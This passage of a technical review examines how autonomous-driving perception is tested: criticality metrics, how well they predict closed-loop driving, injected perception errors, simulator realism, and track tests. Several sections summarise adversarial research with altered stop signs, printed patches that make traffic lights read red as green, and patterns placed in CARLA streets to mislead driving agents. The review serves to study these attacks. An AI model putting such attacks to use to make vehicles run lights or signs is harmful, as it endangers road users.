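Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car accelerates at rate a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at the lower rate b. If both drive at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 23 metres.

Volk and colleagues predict where each object will be over a period 10% longer than the car's braking time. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safe distance in that period. At 50 km/h, the period is 2.5 seconds if the car can brake at 6 m/s², but 6.1 seconds if a wet road limits it to 2.5 m/s², so more missed objects can count as critical on a wet road. For each critical object, they also estimate the impact speed and multiply the score for the frame by 0.9 if a collision would do almost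 no harm, 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, 0.5 if it could cause serious injuries and 0 if it would probably be fatal.

Drawing the evaluation zone too tightly can hide important errors. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a test that excludes a pedestrian for being too far from the road, even though the pedestrian may be running towards the junction.

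In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score missed and phantom objects separately. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any point during the miss. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would require by how long it lasts, to get the speed the car would lose. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than the detector CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and the total loss of speed was about 50% higher.

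On the two datasets used, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. Not all the remaining errors are dangerous, because the filter for possible collisions ignores lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were outside the autonomous vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter filter kept only 2% of missed objects, but it may miss collisions caused by a later manoeuvre.

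The largest speed loss calculated for a single phantom was 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is impossible for a car. The recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so the calculation adds a new demand for braking in every frame, as if the car had not already slowed down. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth a closer look, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

### How well the scores predict driving

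Two studies compared such scores with closed-loop driving. Schreier and colleagues trained eight types of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, from halfway through training and from the end. Each of the 16 detectors sent its output to the same planner, PlanT, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in the CARLA simulator. The researchers counted collisions and computed CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Their planner-centric scores, which did not include PKL, were the distances between the path PlanT chose with the detector's output and the one it chose with the true objects.

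Liao and colleagues tested 12 camera-based detectors in another simulator, Prescan. The car drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed in front of it, and it braked fully whenever it detected an object within braking range. They ran each detector 100 times with different pedestrians, speeds and lighting.

The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the driving results, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship:

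| Score | Driving score (Schreier and colleagues) | Collisions (Schreier and colleagues) | Collision rate (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | – | – | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 | – |
| Distance between the plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 | – |

Schreier and colleagues conclude that testers shouldn't rely on planner-centric scores alone. This is surprising because the scores used the same planner that drove the car, which should have helped. One possible explanation is that averaging over all frames hides a few large, dangerous changes among many small ones. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

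These correlations are uncertain. With 16 detectors, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.852, and from 0.47 to 0.92 for 0.784. With 12 detectors, it runs from 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the detectors are independent. Half of Schreier and colleagues' detectors were earlier versions of the other half. Liao and colleagues' 12 detectors included PGD and ten further-trained versions of it, five of which were trained specifically to cover obstacles better. Their study therefore provides little evidence that NDS-USC would rank unrelated detectors correctly.

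Schreier and colleagues also computed the scores on the same simulated drives in which they counted collisions. Their results show that detection errors and collisions occurred together, but a score computed on separate recorded images might predict driving less well. Each study used only one simulator and one planner or braking rule, but in tests by Miao and colleagues, safety differed greatly between controllers that used the same detectors.

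A high correlation can show that detectors with a higher NDS-USC tend to have fewer collisions. But a developer can't use it alone to decide what score is good enough, because the number of collisions at a given score depends on the traffic, speed and planner.

Open-loop scores for complete plans have similar weaknesses. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for end-to-end driving models. The distance between the planned and human paths predicted closed-loop driving scores poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven models (a perfect predictor would score −1). The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks plans for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models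 scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it.

A score may also stop predicting how well a car drives once developers optimise for that score. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to improve its open-loop driving score, which rose from 0.698 to 0.809. In closed-loop tests, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered the whole planned path, but the car follows only the first part before planning again. Starting slightly too fast therefore barely affected the score, but in closed-loop driving the error accumulated with every new plan.

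### What a traffic light score would weight

None of the perception scores above works for traffic lights without changes. PKL's planner receives the objects around the car and a map of crossings, walkways and car parks, but no signal states, so misreading a red light as green would leave PKL at zero. Ivanovic and Pavone's cost function has no term for traffic lights either. USC measures how well a box covers something the car might hit, which is irrelevant for a light above the road. The validation studies don't cover errors in reading traffic lights, since Schreier and colleagues gave the car the true state of every light and Liao and colleagues' test was about a pedestrian.

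An equivalent score would first have to weight each light by its relevance to the route. Misreading a light for another lane usually has no effect, but excluding such lights from the test would be risky. In the earlier example of a hidden lamp, the detector read the right-turn arrow correctly, but the pipeline then applied its green to traffic going straight. It would be safer to keep every light in the test and score the state the pipeline reports for the signal group controlling the car's route.

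The effect of a traffic-light error depends on both which colour is mistaken for which and how far the car is from the stop line. Kaul and colleagues' two measures could be adapted to account for both. If the pipeline classifies a red light as green until the car is 30 metres from the line, a car at 50 km/h has to brake at 3.5 m/s². If it classifies a green light as red for two seconds, starting at 60 metres, the car brakes at about 1.7 m/s² and loses 12 km/h unnecessarily. The same two-second error starting at 150 metres has no effect if the car would only begin to brake at 99 metres.

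Combining the two kinds of error in one number requires deciding how much needless braking is as bad as running a red light. Existing scores also depend on such judgements, and some of them are unconvincing. For example, one version of the CARLA driving score that Wang and colleagues describe multiplies the result by 0.70 for running a red light and by the same factor for driving too slowly.

Failing to detect a red light is harmless if the pipeline treats an unknown state as red, as ATLAS does, but dangerous under Autoware's rule for signals it has never registered. A tester therefore has to know how the rest of the pipeline handles a missing reading before deciding how to score the error.

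Scores should weight delay separately, because mAP ignores it if the tester compares each output with the frame it came from. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), mAP stayed at 100 out of 100 as the detector's delay increased, while the driving score on the planning benchmark nuPlan and a version of mAP that accounts for delay both fell. For traffic lights, the weight should also depend on which colour the light changes to. Recognising a change to green half a second late only keeps the car waiting, but the same delay for a change to yellow at 50 km/h uses up 7 metres of the distance available for stopping.

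Nobody seems to have published a comparison between such a score and how often cars run red lights. A useful comparison would include detectors with similar error rates but different kinds of error, such as brief misreadings far from the stop line and persistent ones near it, and would test them with more than one planner.

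## Tests of the whole pipeline in simulation

In a driving simulator, testers can count how often a car runs red lights without endangering anyone. The same car can approach the same junction hundreds of times while the tester changes one condition at a time. Testers can use the car's real planner and controller, because these work on positions, speeds and signal states, which the simulator can supply exactly. Perception is harder to include because it needs sensor data. Testers can add typical perception errors to the simulator's exact description of the scene, render artificial sensor data, or reconstruct recorded drives so that the car can leave the recorded path.

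### Injecting errors

A perception error model is a statistical model of a perception system's mistakes. The idea of putting one in place of the sensors and perception software comes from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). If W is the true list of objects around the car and E is the error, the model produces an imperfect list

PEM(W) = W + E

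and the planner responds to this list instead of W.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to real data. They replayed 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the dataset's labels. They then divided the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and sorted the objects in each cell by how much of them was visible. For each combination, the model has two parts:

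- **Detection:** the probability of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it at the previous step.
- **Position:** if the system detects the object, the model draws errors in its distance and direction from a normal distribution.

The first part can reproduce long runs of misses, so it can distinguish the two detectors with 90% recall described earlier, which a model with a single detection rate would treat as identical. But nuScenes has labels for only two frames a second, so the fitted model can't show how errors change within half a second.

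The researchers ran Apollo's driving software in the SVL simulator with error models for three sets of sensors. They repeated each of three scenarios 500 times per set, and counted the runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle:

| Sensors | Pedestrian crosses | Slower vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
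| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. The result applies to Apollo's camera software on nuScenes images, so it does not show that every camera-only car is this dangerous. Where the measured rate was zero, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

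This model never produces a phantom object, because it only adds errors to objects that exist. It also doesn't account for the weather or include traffic lights. A version for traffic lights would need the probability of each reported colour, given the true colour, the distance and the previous report. Estimating how often red is reported as green would take many labelled approaches to traffic lights, since the error should be rare.

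Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Showing this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. Checking that the errors have the right size and distribution is easier but provides weaker evidence.

### Rendering a scene or rebuilding a recorded one

Simulators such as CARLA and SVL can draw the scene from the car's current position and pass the images to the real perception software. The software can then detect phantom objects without anyone having to model them, but the simulator's graphics may be causing these detections. A hazard such as the reflection of a red lamp in a wet road appears only if someone has programmed it. Rendering every image at the camera's full resolution and frame rate also takes much more computing power than injecting errors.

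Other simulators start from recordings of real roads. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, uses three of them: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. They reconstruct a recorded scene and render it along whatever path the simulated car takes. The images can look more realistic than those from a game engine, but the simulator has to estimate the areas that the original cameras never recorded.

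In the AlpaSim tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. If the recorded car drove through a yellow light but the simulated car brakes for it, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore distinguishes such tests from reactive simulation, which can also test interactions with other road users.

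*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) combines reactive traffic with a generative network that produces realistic images to match it. The simulated traffic is designed to create dangerous situations, and the driving models' scores fell sharply. The test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often such situations occur on ordinary roads. The images are also synthetic, so a tester can't assume that a detector will respond to them as it does to real ones.

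### Stop signs that escaped the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined outdoor measurements with error injection to test whether stop signs altered to escape detection would make a car drive past them. They printed full-size signs based on earlier research and filmed them with a phone along a car's path, from 45 metres away to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they used at least 400 frames to calculate how often a detector found the sign.

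They then placed an ordinary stop sign in SVL. In each frame, the program took the correct detection from the simulator and randomly deleted it with the probability measured outdoors for that distance. A tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo and standard controllers made up the rest of the pipeline. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h), with ten runs per speed from different starting positions.

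Depending on the design and the detector, the altered signs escaped detection between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, but none of them caused the car to cross the stop line. The detectors found the signs often enough before the last possible braking point, and the tracker then kept them in memory. The detection rates for two of the detectors were:

| Distance | YOLOv2, normal sign | YOLOv2, altered sign | YOLOv5, normal sign | YOLOv5, altered sign |
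|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0% | 99% | 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89% | 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average share missed** | **66.4%** | **71.2%** | **26.0%** | **41.0%** |

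The 71.2% figure overstates the effect of altering the sign. It is a plain average over the nine ranges, and YOLOv2 found almost nothing beyond 20 metres whether or not the sign was altered. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the normal sign 66.4% of the time, so the alteration added only about 5 percentage points.

The evidence for "no violations" is also weak in this case. Wang and colleagues counted only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for the normal sign, and their detailed results for YOLOv2 cover only 25 mph. That leaves ten runs without a violation, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

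The result depends on hard braking as well. The study's stopping distances, about 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph, imply braking at 6 m/s², roughly an emergency stop. At 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and YOLOv5 hardly ever detected the altered sign from that distance. In tests with this gentler braking, the same sign caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of an older Autoware version.

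### Manipulation designed for the whole system

The team then designed new alterations with the whole system in mind. These concentrated on the distances at which a missed detection could still affect whether the car stopped. In the following cases, the earlier designs had caused no violations, while the new ones had these violation rates:

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
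| YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average is about 70%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, but the rise from zero is far too large to be chance. The lack of violations in the first experiment therefore didn't show that the pipeline was safe, only that those particular signs had failed.

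The distance at which misses occurred mattered more than how many there were. The new sign for YOLOv5 escaped detection 62.3% of the time on average, less than the 71.2% that had caused no violations with YOLOv2. But between 20 and 25 metres, just before a car travelling at 35 mph has to brake, YOLOv5's detection rate fell from 88% with the old design to 7% with the new one.

When the object was a pedestrian, even an earlier design, clothing altered to hide the wearer, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs. A version designed for the whole system raised this to 82%.

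The simulation may underestimate the danger in one respect. It deleted detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses often come in runs.

### Forty-five conditions in PASS

Shen and colleagues had run a similar test a year earlier on PASS, the simulation platform they built for security research. They tested 45 combinations of five speeds (10 to 30 mph), three times of day and three kinds of weather. Two of their three altered signs appeared in SVL's rendered images. The team could not reproduce the third, so it injected misses at the rates published for that sign, regardless of light and weather.

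The most effective sign escaped detection in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it caused violations only at 10 mph. The other two signs caused none at any speed. At noon in sunny weather, the most effective sign escaped detection more often at the speeds where the car stopped. At 10 mph, it went undetected in 91.3% of frames within 10 metres, and the car drove past it in every run. At higher speeds, it went undetected in at least 99.8% of those frames, and the car always stopped.

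The difference comes from the tracker, which drops a sign after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. In that time the car covers 9 metres at 10 mph but 27 metres at 30 mph, so at the higher speed an alteration has to cause misses over a distance three times as long. Speed has the opposite effect when the memory lasts until the car has passed the sign, as described earlier.

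In one of the three versions of the pipeline, the car stopped even at 10 mph, probably because that version also got stop sign locations from a map. A map can protect against a hidden stop sign, but it can't supply the current colour of a traffic light.

### When other parts of the car overrule the network

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three driving agents built by other people: TCP, NEAT and Rails. The agents came from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives in CARLA. All three use cameras but no lidar. The researchers placed specially computed patterns in the simulated street without changing the agents' code.

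Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. A random pattern had no effect on TCP. Patterns designed to steer the car out of its lane misled the networks of TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents compare the network's planned direction with the direction of the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point.

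When the researchers turned this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because of its controller, which converts the planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues estimate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The GPS rule does not protect against unnecessary stops. A route shows where the car should go, but not whether the road is clear or the light is green, so the rule could not catch a misread traffic light either. The findings come from two locations in one town. The researchers also turned off lighting effects on the patterns because simulated daylight bleached their colours, so a printed pattern may be less effective in real sunlight.

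### Disturbed cameras in end-to-end models

Sahu and colleagues tested the end-to-end models Transfuser and Interfuser in CARLA on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They disturbed only the camera images and left lidar and the other sensors unchanged. The driving score is

DS = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. It is multiplied by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. Some of the scores were:

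| Camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe coloured stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe coloured stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe coloured stripes in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur left both models almost unable to drive, even though their lidar still worked. The results for the stripes follow no clear pattern. Interfuser scored higher in 3 of its 18 disturbed tests than in the undisturbed one. The published scores seem to come from single runs, and one collision with a pedestrian halves a run's score, so small differences between scores mean little.

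The score can also hide a change in behaviour. Without disturbance, Interfuser broke no rules but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74.2% of the route. With blur in every 11th frame, it completed the route but received a penalty factor of 0.7, which corresponds to running one red light. The score fell by only 4 points.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. Comparing Interfuser with and without the controller would be a better test.

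### Weather, sensor faults and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *WZPlanner* (2026) compares one such system, SimLingo, with three other methods at simulated roadworks. The test has 76 scenarios, each run in clear daylight, fog at dusk and a storm at night, or 228 routes per method. All four methods had valid results on 211 of these routes. SimLingo had the highest success rate, but a method that combined camera and lidar had the highest driving score. Which of the two is more robust depends on whether the tester counts only fully successful drives or also gives credit for partial ones.

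Closed-loop tests can also show how well such a model recovers from its own mistakes. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a model that sometimes changes lanes too early and then fails to recover safely. Its training data came mainly from expert drivers, who rarely get into such positions.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, RoboDriveVLM, that tests vision-language models under six kinds of sensor corruption. The benchmark is open-loop and scores the predicted path on recorded nuScenes data. Closed-loop tests with the same six corruptions would show whether a car recovers after a bad prediction, and whether a model that handles fog, as in the roadworks test, also handles a failed camera.

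### Checking the simulator against reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, while one that produces unrealistic failures leads engineers to work on problems that don't exist. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions, and 16 had no substantive evaluation.

The most direct check of a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a real road. Shen and colleagues drove towards an altered stop sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence during each approach with its confidence during one simulated approach. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They consider this sufficient for their purpose, but it is weak support for other uses of the simulator. Confidence tends to rise as a car gets closer to a sign, so even a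 crude simulation should produce some correlation. Correlation is also unaffected by constant differences. If simulated confidence were always 0.2 too high, the correlation would be perfect, but a sign with a real confidence of 0.2 would exceed a detection threshold of 0.3 only in the simulator.

A better comparison for traffic lights would use the distance at which the pipeline first recognises the correct colour and how long its misreadings last. Both affect whether the car can stop, and a tester can measure them on the road and in the simulator.

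Another check is to run a detector on matching real and simulated images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates real drives from the KITTI dataset frame by frame from the same camera positions. The study runs three trained perception systems on both versions without retraining them, so any difference in their output must come from the images.

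If the simulated and real scenes don't match, it is harder to identify why a detector performs differently on them. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares a detector's performance on simulated data and on nuScenes, and attributes most of the drop to differences in the sensor data. But it also notes that performance often drops between two real cars with different sensors. A tester should therefore measure the gap between real datasets too. If a detector loses 10 points between two real cars and 12 between a real car and the simulator, the simulator may account for very little of the loss.

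The size of the gap also depends on the sensor, so good results with CARLA's ordinary camera would not reveal a gap in its simulated event camera. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. Detectors improved almost steadily as real data replaced simulated data in training, with a total gain of about 0.115 mAP from all-simulated to all-real data.

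Perception may not be the only source of error. If a simulated car stops at the line and the real one does not, the cause could be late detection, worn brakes, or both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual scene, a real vehicle with virtual objects added to its view of real surroundings, and fully real runs. By replacing one part at a time, a tester can find out whether a difference comes from the images, the brakes and steering, or the driving behaviour.

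Some simulators give different results when a tester repeats the same run. If a car sometimes stops and sometimes crosses the line under identical settings, one failure in fog does not show that fog was the cause. The tester first has to repeat the unchanged run and measure how much the results vary. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same settings, repeating a run adds no information, so the tester has to vary the starting position, traffic or timing. Showing with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 1% takes 299 independent runs without a violation, about 30 times as many as in each case of the stop sign study.

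Some settings make a simulator more repeatable but less realistic. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, CARLA waited for the driving model's response before calculating the next step, so a slow model had no disadvantage. To include the model's delay, the tester has to measure its response time on the car's own computer and delay the simulated commands by the same amount.

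## Tests with real vehicles

Tests on a track use a real car, so testers don't have to simulate the light reaching the lens or the time the car's computer and brakes take to respond. The drawback is that testers can do fewer runs. Recent tests of commercial cars repeated each condition two to five times, while a simulator can repeat it hundreds of times.

In a research vehicle, testers can read the output of every stage of the pipeline, but the vehicle is a prototype rather than a car the public drives. Manufacturers keep the software in commercial cars closed, so testers usually see only what the car displays and does.

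### Printed patches at a closed site in Karlsruhe

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, put printed patches near traffic lights to try to make a pipeline classify red lights as green. They tested the ATLAS pipeline, which some of them had helped to develop, in the vehicle CoCar NextGen. They designed the patches with full access to the detector and images of the lights used in the driving test, which few real attackers would have.

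The tests began with the detector alone. Patches added digitally to images from four public datasets made the detector read red lights as green, but printing a patch could change its effect. One version had this effect when added digitally to images of a mobile traffic light, the kind used at roadworks. When printed, it only stopped the detector from finding the red light. A detection score counts both the missed red light and the false green as errors, but only the false green is dangerous for ATLAS.

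The car then drove itself around Campus East, a restricted site with about 2 km of road. Misleading the whole pipeline was much harder than misleading the detector. The pipeline discarded false lights elsewhere in the image, and lights that the detector missed defaulted to unknown. To change the car's behaviour, a patch had to produce the same wrong colour, with a plausible arrow, over many frames. The results varied with the junction, the sky and the distance:

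| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Several lights for the car's route, one with a patch | The car chose the correct manoeuvre |
| One light, clear sky | Slightly lower confidence, but no false green |
| One light, overcast sky | False green possible, but not in every case |
| One light, medium distance | Red read as green, and the car kept its speed |
| One light, under 7 m | Output sometimes alternated between red and green, so the car alternately held its speed and braked fully |
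| One light, under 2 m | Red recognised every time, but too late to stop before the line |

Pavlitska and colleagues don't give the car's speed, but these distances leave little room to stop. Suppose the stop line is level with the light, and the car has ATLAS's average reaction time and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car first recognises the red light 7 metres away, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 29 km/h or less. At 2 metres, the limit is 14 km/h.

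A second light corrected the error, which is good evidence that redundancy helps, but under ATLAS's rule for signal groups this works only if the prediction for the unaffected light has the higher confidence.

The different results under clear and overcast skies show why the physical test was worthwhile. In simulation, Wong and colleagues could turn off the effect of daylight on their patterns. In Karlsruhe, the patches were exposed to natural daylight and failed under a clear sky. The experiment doesn't establish why, since other conditions may have changed along with the clouds.

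These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Pavlitska and colleagues report no run counts. They describe false greens as inconsistent in cloudy weather but reliable at medium distances, without defining "medium". The detector was trained only on DriveU, so one trained on the ATLAS images as well might respond differently to the patches.

### Altered signs in front of four commercial cars

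Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for their study of commercial traffic sign recognition. They list five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which four of them they used. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. One car did both, so there were five functions in total.

The team reproduced three published methods of altering signs so that detectors miss them, because none of the original groups had released its code. They used each method to design one sign based on each of two detectors, so each of the five functions faced six altered signs, or 30 combinations. They ran the tests on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h) three times. The attack counted as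 successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

All five functions recognised the normal signs every time. With the altered signs, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, both against one car's stop sign recognition, succeeded in all three runs, giving 6 successes in 90 runs, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on detectors other than the ones the signs were designed for.

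The two percentages measure different things. The original papers generally averaged over individual frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. The published rates were also a poor guide to which signs would work. One of the two successful signs came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9%, while the method with the highest, 89.8%, never succeeded.

Three runs are too few to estimate each combination's success rate precisely. No successes in three runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, because each approach already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. They say they stopped at three because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car. At that pace, 30 runs per sign would take more than 20 hours,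 and the light would not stay constant for that long.

The low speed probably helped the cars, since it gave them 22 seconds to detect a sign as they drove 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because they counted all sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four, and they assumed that all of a brand's models share the same system.

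### How a vanished sign revealed a memory

To find out why the altered signs failed so often, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a normal sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been and watched the display.

A speed limit normally appears on these cars' displays only once the car is about halfway past the sign. In all three cars that recognised speed limits, the limit appeared at the right place even though the sign had been gone for up to a minute. One of these cars also recognised stop signs, and it kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign's original position. The fourth car did not retain the stop sign in any run.

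Three of the cars appear to store both the type of sign and its position. An ordinary tracker typically keeps a missing object for at most three seconds, so it can't explain a memory of 60 seconds. A simple timer can't explain it either, since the display changed at a particular place rather than after a fixed time. The cars also couldn't have taken the signs from a map, because the researchers had put them up temporarily in a car park.

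Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the system needs to detect it only once. Wang and colleagues tested the altered signs on six research detectors, which missed them in 39.1% of frames on average. When they accounted for memory, the attack's estimated success rate over a whole approach to the sign fell to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% they had measured in the cars.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The results by function show no sign that the cars with a memory did better:

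| Car and function | Altered sign missed | Remembers a sign that has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop signs | 0 of 18 runs | No |
| Car 2, stop signs | 6 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limits | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limits | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limits | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |

Car 1, the only car without a memory, resisted every altered sign, and the only function that failed had a memory. Car 1 may have a better detector. The scoring may also have helped it, because a stop sign counted as recognised if the car displayed it before passing, so a brief detection could have been enough.

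This test is between the component level and the system level. It covers the camera, the detector, the memory and the display, but not automated driving, because a person drove the car. A car may display a stop sign without braking for it, or use a detection that it doesn't display. The display also doesn't show how early the car recognised a speed limit sign, because the limit appears only after the car has passed the sign.

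### Pedestrian braking at night

Tests of automatic emergency braking avoid the display problem because they measure whether the car slows down. They use people-shaped targets, so they provide no direct evidence about traffic lights, but they are among the few independent tests of how commercial perception systems respond to changes in light and appearance.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small 2023-model SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult-sized mannequin moved into its path from either side. The mannequin wore white clothing, black clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit (0 lux)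 or lit by towers to 10 or 20 lux. The US highway authority recommends 20 lux.

The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. On average, the Honda slowed by 22% before impact, the Mazda by 41% and the Subaru by 98%. The Mazda hit the mannequin slightly more often than the Honda, but usually at a lower speed.

Some of the average speed reductions were:

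| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, any street lighting, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |

Reflective strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, but the Honda and the Mazda didn't slow at all in tests with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as a human figure. Testers therefore can't assume that making an object easier for people to see also makes it easier for a perception system to detect.

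The mannequin in this test wore strips over black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them over bright fluorescent material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers that case. The American Automobile Association tested four cars at 40 km/h, with the mannequin first in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision:

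| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the high-visibility clothes raised the total from 12 to 13 out of 20, but the effect differed between cars. The Malibu improved, while the Accord got worse and hit the mannequin at full speed every time.

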